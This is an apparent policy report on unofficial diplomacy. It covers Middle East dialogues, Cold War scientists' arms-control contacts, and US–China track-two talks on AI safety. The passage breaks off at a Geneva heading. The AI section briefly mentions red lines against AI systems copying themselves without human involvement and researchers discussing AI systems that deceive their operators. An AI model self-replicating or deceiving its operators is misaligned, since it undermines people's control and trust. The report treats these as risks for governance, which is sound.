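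Whichever explanation is right, Oslo is much better evidence that private contact can help produce an agreement than that it can sustain one. It may also not be typical of how agreements come about. In 1995, Israelis and Palestinians held more unofficial talks in Stockholm, in close collaboration with senior officials on both sides. According to Allen and colleagues, these talks helped produce an understanding of what a final settlement would contain, but no formal negotiations followed. Both channels dealt with the same conflict and had well-connected participants, so those two factors cannot explain why only Oslo led to a signed agreement.

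Much of the unofficial work meant to contribute to official negotiations ended when those negotiations collapsed. Projects aimed at a concrete outcome fell from 28 before the intifada to 9 after it, while those aimed at better relationships stayed at 14. Some organisers campaigned for public support instead. The Geneva Initiative, whose participants had drafted a complete two-state plan, did so because it no longer had official backing.

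### Yemen and Syria

Paffenholz and Hashem studied two wars in which official talks had largely stalled. Between October 2020 and August 2021 they interviewed 31 people, including organisers, participants, donors and people involved in the official talks, then tested their findings in workshops with 25 more. They conclude that many people were attempting transfer but that it had mostly failed. UN Women, which commissioned the study, supports some of the initiatives concerned and would presumably have preferred a more positive result, which makes this one a little more believable.

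The biggest obstacle was the state of the official talks. One interviewee said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product." Another had belonged to a group of Syrian experts that met only twice. The group gave its conclusions, without names, to the UN envoy, who passed them to the government and opposition delegations. Nobody told the experts what happened next. The interviewee guessed that the government had "binned" the conclusions and that the opposition had perhaps read some.

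Even when interviewees could point to a success, they sometimes disagreed about whether it was one. During the 2018 peace talks on Yemen in Sweden, a group of Yemeni women advised the UN envoy. One person who was there said parts of the resulting roadmap came directly from Yemeni women's recommendations. Another interviewee said the advisers appeared in photographs but were not in the room for the meetings. Both accounts could be true, since the envoy met the group separately each morning, but a researcher who heard only one would have reached a very different conclusion about the group.

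Earlier researchers had described dialogues that passed on complete documents, such as a draft peace agreement or constitution. Nobody Paffenholz and Hashem consulted mentioned this. People in Yemen and Syria talked about research, skills and policy recommendations. One interviewee working on Yemen found it hard to reach Saudi and Emirati officials, so they talked to think tanks in those countries, knowing the governments would be paying attention. The interviewee did not expect this to change minds, but thought it could raise possibilities and show how the governments were likely to react.

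### Friendlier attitudes and unchanged policies

Many organisers hope to change how participants see each other. There is much more psychological research on this kind of change than research on diplomacy. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies and found that contact between groups typically reduces prejudice. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.21 between contact and prejudice, so contact would account for roughly 4% of the variation in prejudice among individuals.

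Pettigrew and Tropp did not think selective publication explained this result, and they found larger effects in the more rigorous studies. Later reviews are less encouraging. In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Lowe (2025) looked only at experiments whose researchers had publicly registered in advance what they would measure, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result or emphasise whichever outcome looked best.

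| Review | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, experimental and other | 0.43 |
| Paluck and colleagues, 2019 | 27 experiments | 0.39 |
| Clochard, 2024 | 44 papers on experiments | 0.22 |
| Lowe | 41 pre-registered experiments | 0.08 (0.13 when contact came with something else, such as training) |

An effect of 0.08 would raise the share of people giving a friendly answer from 50% to 54%. Dialogue organisers try to create the four conditions that psychologists have long recommended: equal status, a common goal, cooperation and support from authority. In Lowe's data, face-to-face contact that met all four conditions worked no better than other contact, although experiments that varied a single condition tended to find that it helped.

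These experiments differ a lot from diplomacy. The median one involved an hour of contact, and half introduced each participant to only one person from the other group. Members of a track-two group may meet for days at a time over several years. Lowe's most useful result here is that contact improved people's behaviour and attitudes more towards those they had met than towards the other group as a whole. This weakens the hope that a workshop will reconcile two peoples, but it matters less to an official who only needs to know whether one particular person at a lab is telling the truth.

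Fisher and colleagues report that most dialogues have improved how participants think and feel about the other side. Fewer studies measured behaviour, and studies disagree on whether the improvement lasts. Some found that it disappeared after participants went home, especially if the conflict continued.

Even a lasting change in a participant's views has to get through four steps to become policy. The participant has to keep the new view among sceptical colleagues, get a hearing from someone with power and persuade that person, who then needs enough political support to act. If each step had a 60% chance of success, independently of the others, an idea would get through all four only about 13% of the time. An agreement requires all four steps to succeed on both sides.

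The people who attend may also be the ones who least need persuading. Nearly half of the practitioners in Çuhadar and Dayton's study worried about inviting the "usual suspects", who mostly favoured peacebuilding before they arrived. AI dialogues could easily have the same problem if they mainly attract lab staff and officials who already worry about safety.

Often the two sides understand each other but want incompatible things. Of the 39 practitioners, 35 considered psychological causes such as distrust and prejudice central to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Palestinians were more likely than the others to mention the occupation and the imbalance of power. Some practitioners who considered the occupation critically important still ran projects that addressed only prejudice, perhaps because donors would pay for them. Israelis and Palestinians who come to like each other in such a project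 still belong to peoples that claim the same land. Similarly, a chief executive may like and trust the officials who want to delay a launch but still lose money if the company agrees.

Friendly contact might even weaken support for change. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* covers 98 studies of disadvantaged groups. Members who had more contact with the advantaged group perceived slightly less injustice and were slightly less supportive of policies to repair it. Both correlations were only −0.07, varied between studies and could have other explanations, so they are little more than a reason to watch for the effect.

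### Why success is hard to prove

The interim nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers in November 2013 looks like a strong case of transfer. Influential Americans and Iranians had been meeting unofficially for more than ten years. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, and Puneet Talwar of the White House's national security staff had both taken part in such talks, and Talwar later played an important role in secret official negotiations. Allen and colleagues compare the deal's terms with proposals that American participants had published earlier and show that they were similar. One proposal would have let Iran enrich uranium to no more than 3.5% to 5%, and under the deal Iran stopped enriching above 5%.

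The resemblance is weaker evidence of the dialogues' influence than it seems. Nuclear power stations commonly run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, so negotiators might well have chosen the same limit without the dialogues. Heavy sanctions and the recent election of a new president may also have pushed Iran towards a deal. Zarif's and Talwar's experience of each other's side is better evidence that the dialogues helped, but governments may choose the same sort of person for informal dialogues and official negotiations.

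To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar disputes with and without unofficial talks, which almost nobody has done. Most studies of transfer cover a single case, and the comparative ones generally compare dialogues with other dialogues. Ronald Fisher, for example, examined nine violent conflicts in which people had tried problem-solving workshops and found that the workshops often helped. But people are more likely to hold and attend workshops when both sides are already interested in a settlement, and in those conflicts agreements might have followed anyway. Studies can also understate the workshops' effect if organisers choose the most hopeless conflicts because diplomats have given up on them.

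Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Çuhadar and Dayton asked organisers whether they thought their own strategies had worked. Fisher helped develop the workshop method that he later evaluated. The field is also small. Esra Cuhadar (also spelled Çuhadar) wrote the 2009 comparison and co-wrote both the 2012 survey and the 2023 review, which relies partly on the 2009 comparison. Several papers that agree may therefore represent fewer independent opinions than they appear to. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and these researchers are quite frank about failures.

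Outsiders can seldom check the accounts, because the meetings are confidential. Some of Paffenholz and Hashem's interviewees talked about their programmes but would not let them quote or even summarise what they said. One doubted that anybody could trace an idea through all its versions and show that it came from track two. Secrecy probably hides successes as well as failures, since a minister who adopts an idea from an unofficial meeting has little reason to say where it came from.

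Randomised experiments could address some of these problems, but Fisher and colleagues found few, and those tested for changes in individuals. There is therefore fairly solid evidence that dialogues can improve participants' understanding of each other, but much weaker evidence that they change what governments do. Nobody has a good estimate of how often they do so.

### Influence and candour

Herman Kraft described an "autonomy dilemma" in which dialogue participants with close ties to officials have better information and more influence but think less critically, which weakens the group's analysis. Fisher and colleagues, who cite Kraft, find that the relationship between participants' closeness to decision-makers and a dialogue's influence is less simple than the steady increase many scholars have assumed.

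An adviser who hopes for a job in the next government cannot easily say that the government's position makes no sense. An independent academic can say so, but may not know anyone who would act on it. Labs and governments face the same choice between candor and influence when they decide whom to send to a private meeting. A chief executive can commit the company but will be reluctant to tell an official that its safeguards are poor. One of the company's researchers might admit this but be unable to get the safeguards fixed.

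Breaks seem to help participants speak more openly. A participant in meetings on Syria told Paffenholz and Hashem that the best conversations happened during the breaks, because it was hard to speak openly in the larger room. But Paffenholz and Hashem point out that women may find it harder than men to join informal conversations with male decision-makers.

Organisers can also divide the work among different people. According to Fisher and colleagues, Agha and colleagues consider it essential for a dialogue to have a senior politician as its mentor or chaperone. That politician could carry ideas to the government, so the other participants could be people with less to lose by speaking freely. At Oslo, academics first explored what might be possible, and officials then took over.

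Another compromise is to invite people who have recently left office. The Americans in the Iran dialogues included a former defence secretary, William Perry, and a former under secretary of state, Thomas Pickering, both with close ties to the Obama administration. Former officials no longer have to defend a government's position, and their old colleagues may still take their calls. But those who want to return to government have some of the same reasons for caution as serving officials, and the rest will know fewer people there each year.

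## What did scientists' private contacts contribute to arms control?

Scientists' private contacts helped arms control most when a government already wanted to act but lacked an idea, a foreign partner or a convincing demonstration. The contacts failed to expose a violation that the Soviet government was determined to hide. Cold War scientists resemble today's AI experts more than most participants in track-two talks do, because they were specialists discussing a dangerous technology and some of them advised the officials in charge of it. Since 1991, historians have been able to read some Soviet papers, so they can sometimes check what participants remember.

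### Pugwash and the argument against missile defence

The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village that hosted the first one in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War who had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. Many American scientists had concluded that these defences would make nuclear war more likely.

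Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 200 (these numbers are invented). If one side fires everything, 800 warheads get through. But if it first destroys three-quarters of the other side's missiles on the ground, the other side can fire back only 250 warheads, and only 50 of those get through. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to strike first. In calmer times, each would build more warheads to overwhelm the other's defence, which costs less than improving its own.

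Soviet scientists did not find this obvious, since their own military still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent. Two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January but had become more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to informal meetings in between. According to *Arms Control Physics*, a 1989 Physics Today article by the physicist Frank von Hippel, two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government.

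Much of the persuading happened outside the main Pugwash conferences. Kubbig's *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) gives much of the credit to a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led its American side until 1975. Jeremy Stone, later director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two missile-defense sites, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one.

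There is good evidence that the Americans changed some Soviet scientists' minds, but much less that those scientists changed their leaders' minds. Leonid Brezhnev and a handful of colleagues made the decision, and few records survive of the advice they received. The scientists had the connections to reach them, and Soviet officials followed the discussions closely and attended a meeting of Doty's group in December 1967. But in June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected much the same argument from the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara. Either the scientists hadn't yet reached Kosygin or they had failed to persuade him.

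The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the scientists' influence in the 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. Abrams (2001), in a favourable review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, praises the book's careful comparison of that influence with other explanations. One piece of evidence is a memo that Millionshchikov drafted for the Soviet Academy of Sciences in September 1972. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes it and lists six agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty. The memo is a Soviet source from the period, but Millionshchikov was a leading Pugwash participant reporting to the body that sent him, so he had strong reason to be generous about Pugwash's influence.

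The Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Adler (1992) lists several in *The emergence of cooperation*, including the American lead in technology, the wish to make nuclear parity official, better relations with the West and the chance to spend the savings on civilians. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) similarly argues that the treaty lasted because people who wanted disarmament, stability or a military advantage could all support it.

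Perhaps the most serious rival explanation is that the Soviet leaders thought missile defence would not work. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reproduces a CIA paper from August 1970 in which analysts noted that the Soviets had greatly reduced their plans for defending Moscow. The analysts thought the Soviets had probably realised that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the system. If so, the Soviet leaders gave up very little by signing the treaty, and might have signed it without ever hearing of crisis stability. The scientists may still have had some influence, because Americans had also told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 that ABMs would fail against a determined adversary. Some of the Soviet pessimism may have come from those conversations, and some from the Soviet engineers' own disappointing results.

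Adler argues that American experts developed the theory of arms control, that the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders would therefore have heard the argument from American officials anyway, as Kosygin did. Adler's history is stronger evidence that ideas mattered than that private meetings did.

Official negotiators still had to produce the treaty. Burr's documents show the two delegations working through it article by article, while Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, ran a backchannel to the Soviets. Congress was so reluctant to pay for missile defence that in August 1969 the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate. When the Americans proposed in April 1970 to limit each side to a defence of its capital, the Soviets showed interest at once.

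On this evidence, the scientists' contacts are about as likely as not to have made a decisive difference to the Soviet position. They probably helped Soviet leaders to understand the American argument sooner and to trust that it wasn't a trick. The contacts were also cheap. The American branch of Pugwash had an income of $21,000 in 1964, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

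By the 1980s, some of the scientists had much better access to senior leaders. Garwin (2025) recalls that Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy, had taken part in arms control discussions linked to Pugwash and advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on advanced weapons. Velikhov travelled to Britain with Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power the following March.

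Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused. Opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviets could cheat by setting off small explosions underground, perhaps in huge caverns that would muffle the shock. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions and told the audience, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it."

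von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, describe what happened next. All three took part, so theirs is an insiders' account. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran, of an American environmental group called the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), came to a Moscow workshop with a plan for seismic stations around each country's main test site. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed. The NRDC quickly raised $1 million from American foundations, according to *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), and American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July.

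The American scientists needed official permission. On the day they arrived, the Communist Party's leadership approved the project in the CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986). The leadership accepted a memo from six senior figures, including the foreign and defence ministers, and put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side. It also instructed the party's propaganda department to publicise the project through an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the monitoring stations. Velikhov's friendship with the Americans helped them gain access, but the Soviet leaders opened the test site because they wanted the world to see it.

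The stations were sensitive. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that seismometers in 300-foot boreholes would detect explosions of only a few tons on the test site. Cochran's *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban* describes how fourteen American scientists and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions in September 1987 to test the stations. One chemical explosion of about 10 tons near the site showed up clearly on an instrument 255 kilometres away. The legal limit on underground nuclear tests was 150 kilotons, 15,000 times larger.

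But the stations did not monitor the nearby Soviet nuclear tests. When the Soviets prepared to resume testing in February 1987, after a new American test, they told the American team to switch off its equipment for at least three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. As they prepared their fourth test that year, an NRDC lawyer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon* that they had given the same order before each test since the first. A monitoring system cannot verify a test ban if the monitored country can have it turned off before a test. The experiment did show how well such stations could detect a small explosion if a treaty required the Soviets to leave them running.

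Even this was only partly new, because a seismic array in Norway had already detected a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. It was harder to tell a small or muffled nuclear test from an earthquake or a mining blast, and seismologists disagreed about whether results from one part of Kazakhstan would apply across the Soviet Union. The project's most important finding was probably the political one, that the Soviet government would let foreigners with scientific instruments live beside a secret weapons site.

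The American government was less welcoming than the Soviet one. It would let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched a US nuclear test and a demonstration of the American method for measuring one. They declined, and did not get to Nevada until 1988. The NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, had connections in the Reagan administration that helped speed up the permits for the equipment. These ordinary domestic connections were as useful here as the much more celebrated friendship between Cochran and Velikhov.

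The project had a quick effect in Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for the first time to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The NRDC credited its project with winning over moderate members. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide, remembers the vote as a complete surprise even to supporters of a test ban. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, he also stresses that the bill bound the United States only if the Soviets held back too. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure two months later. Congress did not force a halt to testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so it is hard to credit that law mainly to three seismic stations.

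In 1988 the two governments each measured one of the other's nuclear tests in an official Joint Verification Experiment, and then ratified the treaty containing the 150-kiloton limit. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* says that Velikhov, Cochran and their colleagues proposed the experiment and broke the deadlock. That probably gives them too much credit. By the NRDC's own account, in April 1986, a month before it signed its agreement, President Reagan had invited the Soviets to watch a test and see the American measuring method. The scientists may have made the experiment easier for the Soviets to accept, but the two governments could well have agreed to it without them.

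### A warhead in the Black Sea

The Black Sea experiment tested whether inspectors could detect nuclear weapons on a ship without going near them. American sea-launched cruise missiles could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe, so the Soviets wanted a treaty to cover them. US negotiators replied that nobody could distinguish nuclear cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive inspections.

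With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov borrowed the missile cruiser *Slava* for a day on 5 July 1989. The crew loaded a nuclear-armed cruise missile into a launcher. A Soviet helicopter carrying a neutron detector then flew past and detected the warhead from as far as 70 metres away. On deck, American and Soviet physicists measured the warhead's gamma rays, whose energies can identify the materials inside.

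This disproved the claim that detection was impossible, at least for one warhead on a cooperating ship. The detector responded to neutrons from plutonium-240, so a weapon without plutonium, or one behind heavy shielding, would be much harder to find. Because the range was only seventy metres, an inspector would also need permission to come close. The results did not lead to a treaty on naval missiles. In 1991 the two presidents each promised to take such weapons off their ships, without inspections, and that dealt with most of the problem.

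Velikhov used similar visits to settle factual disputes. In 1987 he took a group that included three members of Congress to a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American officials had already said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors could see that it was an early-warning radar and not built to direct a missile defence, but the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation and the government began to tear the radar down. The visit had given both sides a shared description of the radar.

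Von Hippel's 1989 article in Physics Today compares independent scientists to scouts who map technical territory before governments send in their own experts. The comparison fits these projects well. It also helps explain why their results are hard to assess, because an approach that scientists worked out first often looks obvious once governments have adopted it.

### Weapons laboratories after the Soviet collapse

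When the Soviet Union broke up, governments that had worried about a deliberate attack also began to worry that an unpaid guard or engineer might steal uranium and sell it. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, visited his Russian counterparts in their closed cities in February 1992. *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), a collection he edited with contributions from scientists on both sides, describes the two decades of joint work that followed.

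The laboratories began with joint experiments in basic physics, which gave the two groups a reason to keep meeting. From 1994 they worked together on protecting nuclear material. The United States paid for fences, radiation monitors at the gates and computerised inventories at dozens of Russian sites. The inventories mattered as much as the fences because the Soviet system had relied on guards and secrecy. Without an exact count of a site's plutonium, staff may not notice when some goes missing.

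Hecker's contacts were particularly useful at Semipalatinsk, the Kazakh test site where the American seismologists had worked in 1986. The Soviet army had left plutonium in tunnels there, and by the late 1990s people were digging nearby for scrap metal. Kazakhstan owned the land, the United States had money, and only Russian scientists knew exactly where the material was and in what form. Russia had good reasons to keep the details of old weapons experiments secret, so an official request from Washington might well have gone unanswered for years. Hecker visited the site in 1998 and showed Russian colleagues photographs of the digging. The three governments eventually agreed to seal the plutonium in, and finished the work in 2012.

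Another conversation had larger consequences. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had studied uranium markets, approached Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister and weapons physicist. Neff suggested that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. According to von Hippel and colleagues, Mikhailov liked the idea, and Neff published it in *The New York Times* that month. From 1993 to 2013, the resulting deal turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, into roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. The sales earned about $17 billion.

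This is an unusually clear case of a scientist's idea reaching an official, because we know who proposed it, at which meeting, and to whom. Neff and Mikhailov did not need a long friendship to make that possible. The deal appealed to almost everyone, so someone else might have proposed it a year or two later, but that delay could have mattered a lot with the economy collapsing and uranium poorly guarded.

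Nobody can say how many thefts, if any, the fences prevented. In late 1991, before Hecker's first visit, Congress had voted money to secure Soviet weapons, so some official programme would have existed without him. The scientists probably got it into the most secret sites sooner.

The exchanges declined sharply when relations worsened. Russian security services restricted visits during the 2000s, and both governments cut back contacts after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. That December Russian officials told the Americans that most of the joint security work in Russia would stop, and in October 2016 Moscow suspended an agreement on research between the two countries' nuclear institutes. By then many of the scientists had known each other for more than twenty years and could still write to each other, but they could not get each other access to their facilities. The fences and inventories remained,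 but Russia had to maintain them alone.

Evangelista (1995) observed in *The paradox of state strength* that as the Soviet system loosened after 1989, foreign scientists and their Russian allies became freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them carried out. In 1986 Velikhov had needed to convince only a few men at the top. When a government is more open, scientists can talk to more people in it, but each of those people has less power to decide.

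### The weapons programme that scientists did not expose

Millionshchikov's 1972 memo also credited Pugwash with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. Within about two years of signing it, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that secretly developed these weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. Founders Pledge suggests that more foreign contacts might have prevented this, but Soviet biologists already had some, which counts against the suggestion. According to former members of the programme, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist well regarded in the West, helped persuade the leadership to apply modern genetics to weapons. He and Velikhov were both vice presidents of the Academy of Sciences, but he used his access to leaders to help create several secret sites, while Velikhov used his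 to open one up.

Scientists' friendships with foreigners did not expose the programme, because few scientists both knew about it and could travel or speak freely to foreigners. Biopreparat's institutes also did real work on vaccines and medicines, so their staff could talk truthfully about that, and they would have risked prison by telling a foreign colleague the rest. However sincere the friendship, their assurances were not useful because, like the contact in the earlier example, they would have vouched either way.

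A nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a fermenter growing anthrax produces no signal that outsiders can detect, and it looks much like one growing a vaccine. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections to make up for this.

In April 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons for years, thought the Soviet explanation was plausible, and in 1988 he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States to present it. Many American scientists found them convincing. In this case, professional contact failed to expose a false story and also gave it a respectable audience.

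Meselson went to Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed. He and his colleagues interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been. Their 1994 article in *Science* reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory in the direction the wind blew on one particular day. Tainted meat could not explain that pattern. Years of talking to Soviet colleagues had helped lead Meselson to the wrong conclusion, which he corrected when he could collect his own data.

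By then the West already knew about the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and had contacted the British while in France on business in October 1989. British and American officials visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts had cleaned up and kept to a cover story. Ken Alibek, a senior official who helped to deceive the visitors, later moved to the United States and described how it was done. A visit is therefore not enough either if the hosts decide what the visitors may see and test.

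### Why some contacts worked

| Case | Political opening | Access to leaders | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Both governments wanted an agreement | Likely, but poorly recorded | Radars and launchers, by satellite |
| Seismic stations | Gorbachev's halt to testing | Velikhov advised Gorbachev | Shaking of the ground |
| Black Sea experiment | Gorbachev's policy of openness | Velikhov again | Neutrons and gamma rays |
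| Laboratory work and uranium deal | Soviet collapse and shortage of money | Mikhailov became a minister | Quantities of nuclear material |
| Biological weapons | Better relations in 1972, but no wish to open laboratories | Ovchinnikov, who promoted the programme | Very little without free access |

Scientists had access to leaders in every case in the table, including the failure, so access alone is not enough. It helps well-connected scientists advance whatever they want. The biological case differs from the others mainly in the last column, and in the government's unwillingness to let anyone improve on what that column describes. Kubbig attributes Pugwash's success to a timely subject, lasting networks and the discovery of common interests. A neglected factor may be that scientists also need something concrete to point to when common interests are in doubt.

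The table covers only famous cases, and most private meetings between scientists had no recorded result, so it cannot show how often such contacts succeed. It suggests that these contacts were better at starting cooperation than at policing it. The seismologists had to switch off their equipment when it mattered, and the laboratory scientists lost their access when their governments fell out.

Unlike these scientists, many AI experts work for companies competing to sell the technology. Cochran's employer would have gained nothing commercially if testing had stopped in Nevada but continued in Kazakhstan. A lab engineer who proposes a way to check dangerous models may be proposing a rule that her company can meet easily and its rivals cannot. She may also be unable to describe her company's methods without revealing commercially valuable information. Cochran could raise funds and buy his own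 seismometers, but an independent researcher who wants to examine an unreleased model needs its owner's permission.

Like AI labs, the weapons laboratories had secrets and wanted to outdo each other, yet they cooperated for twenty years. They did so largely by choosing work, such as guarding uranium, that did not require either side to reveal how its warheads were built. AI labs might find it easiest to cooperate on similar tasks, such as warning each other about stolen models or agreeing how to report a flaw, where an engineer can be frank without helping a competitor build a better product.

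## What have unofficial talks between the US and China on AI safety achieved?

Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese have produced a glossary, joint statements on what AI systems should never do, and a few dozen experts who know each other well. It is much less clear whether the talks have changed what either government does. The two governments have taken two notable steps together: they issued a statement on nuclear weapons in 2024 and announced a dialogue on AI in May 2026. Unofficial talks may have helped with both, but each has a simpler explanation.

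### Who meets whom

The longest-running channel is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. It began in October 2019 and covers AI in national security. It has met 12 times, with nearly 40 experts in the delegations, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest. Two private foundations fund it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. It has continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US administration.

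R. David Edelman, one of the former officials on the American side, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, and hope outsiders will supply ideas. Governments can then take up an idea or deny any connection with it. Edelman did not think an unofficial, or track-two, group could ever claim better access than official negotiators.

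The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for AI researchers. FAR.AI acts as their umbrella organisation, according to Founders Pledge. There have been five meetings since October 2023, in England, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award for computing, attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat. Some of these may not include Americans. Other, broader dialogues cover AI among several subjects. One of these held its eighth meeting in Beijing in October 2025, where former officials, academics and people from industry discussed semiconductors and other digital matters. They agreed on a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China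 Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

The Chinese participants are probably closer to their government than the American participants are to theirs. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expected this because the Chinese government has more political influence over universities and companies than the US government does. According to China Focus, the people in Washington who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI mostly move in different professional circles. An idea that both delegations like may therefore reach officials in Beijing but no one with influence in Washington. In Cuhadar's Israeli–Palestinian cases, transfer worked less well when an idea reached only one side.

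### A glossary and some red lines

The Brookings–Tsinghua group's most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms in national security. The group discussed the first six terms, including weapons systems and autonomous weapons, at its ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The group published the glossary that August and updated it in January 2026. The glossary lists American and Chinese definitions side by side without merging them.

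Agreeing on definitions is useful because the two countries may understand the same word differently. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American might take this to mean that a model's operators can stop it, but Kimmel points out that such words can also refer to protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. If the two governments promised each other "controllable" AI without defining it, China could keep the promise by replacing American chips with Chinese ones.

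No mechanism feeds the glossary's definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards agency. The two governments have not even agreed on a name for the technology. In September 2026, the White House announced their dialogue as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government announced it as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both announcements.

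The best-known result of the AI researchers' talks is the statement from their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, which set out five red lines that participants from both countries agreed nobody should cross. One prohibits AI systems from copying themselves without human involvement, and another prohibits the use of AI to develop weapons. The red lines are not binding. To enforce the one on copying, a government would have to define copying, choose a test for it and get access to the model, all of which official negotiators would find hard to settle. At their Shanghai meeting, the researchers discussed AI systems that deceive their operators.

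Crisis exercises would be a more practical outcome of the talks. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, proposed in May 2026 that the two countries hold joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. One exercise could simulate an AI malfunction that looks like a deliberate attack, which she has warned might happen.

### The nuclear statement

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, credits unofficial dialogues on AI with having "informed" later official negotiations. The timing is consistent with this claim, since the Brookings–Tsinghua group had been discussing AI and national security for five years and had included autonomous weapons in its list of terms nine months before the statement. But the claim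 is about many dialogues, and supporting it in this case would require tracing a proposal from a particular meeting to the people who negotiated the statement.

In its newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI credits the nuclear statement to official talks in May 2024, even though it takes part in unofficial dialogues and has some reason to play up their importance.

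Unofficial talks may also have had little to achieve. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, and that each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other did. On this account, unofficial talks could at most have made the two leaders more comfortable saying in public what they both intended anyway. They may well have done that, but it would be a small contribution to a limited agreement.

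### What went wrong in Geneva

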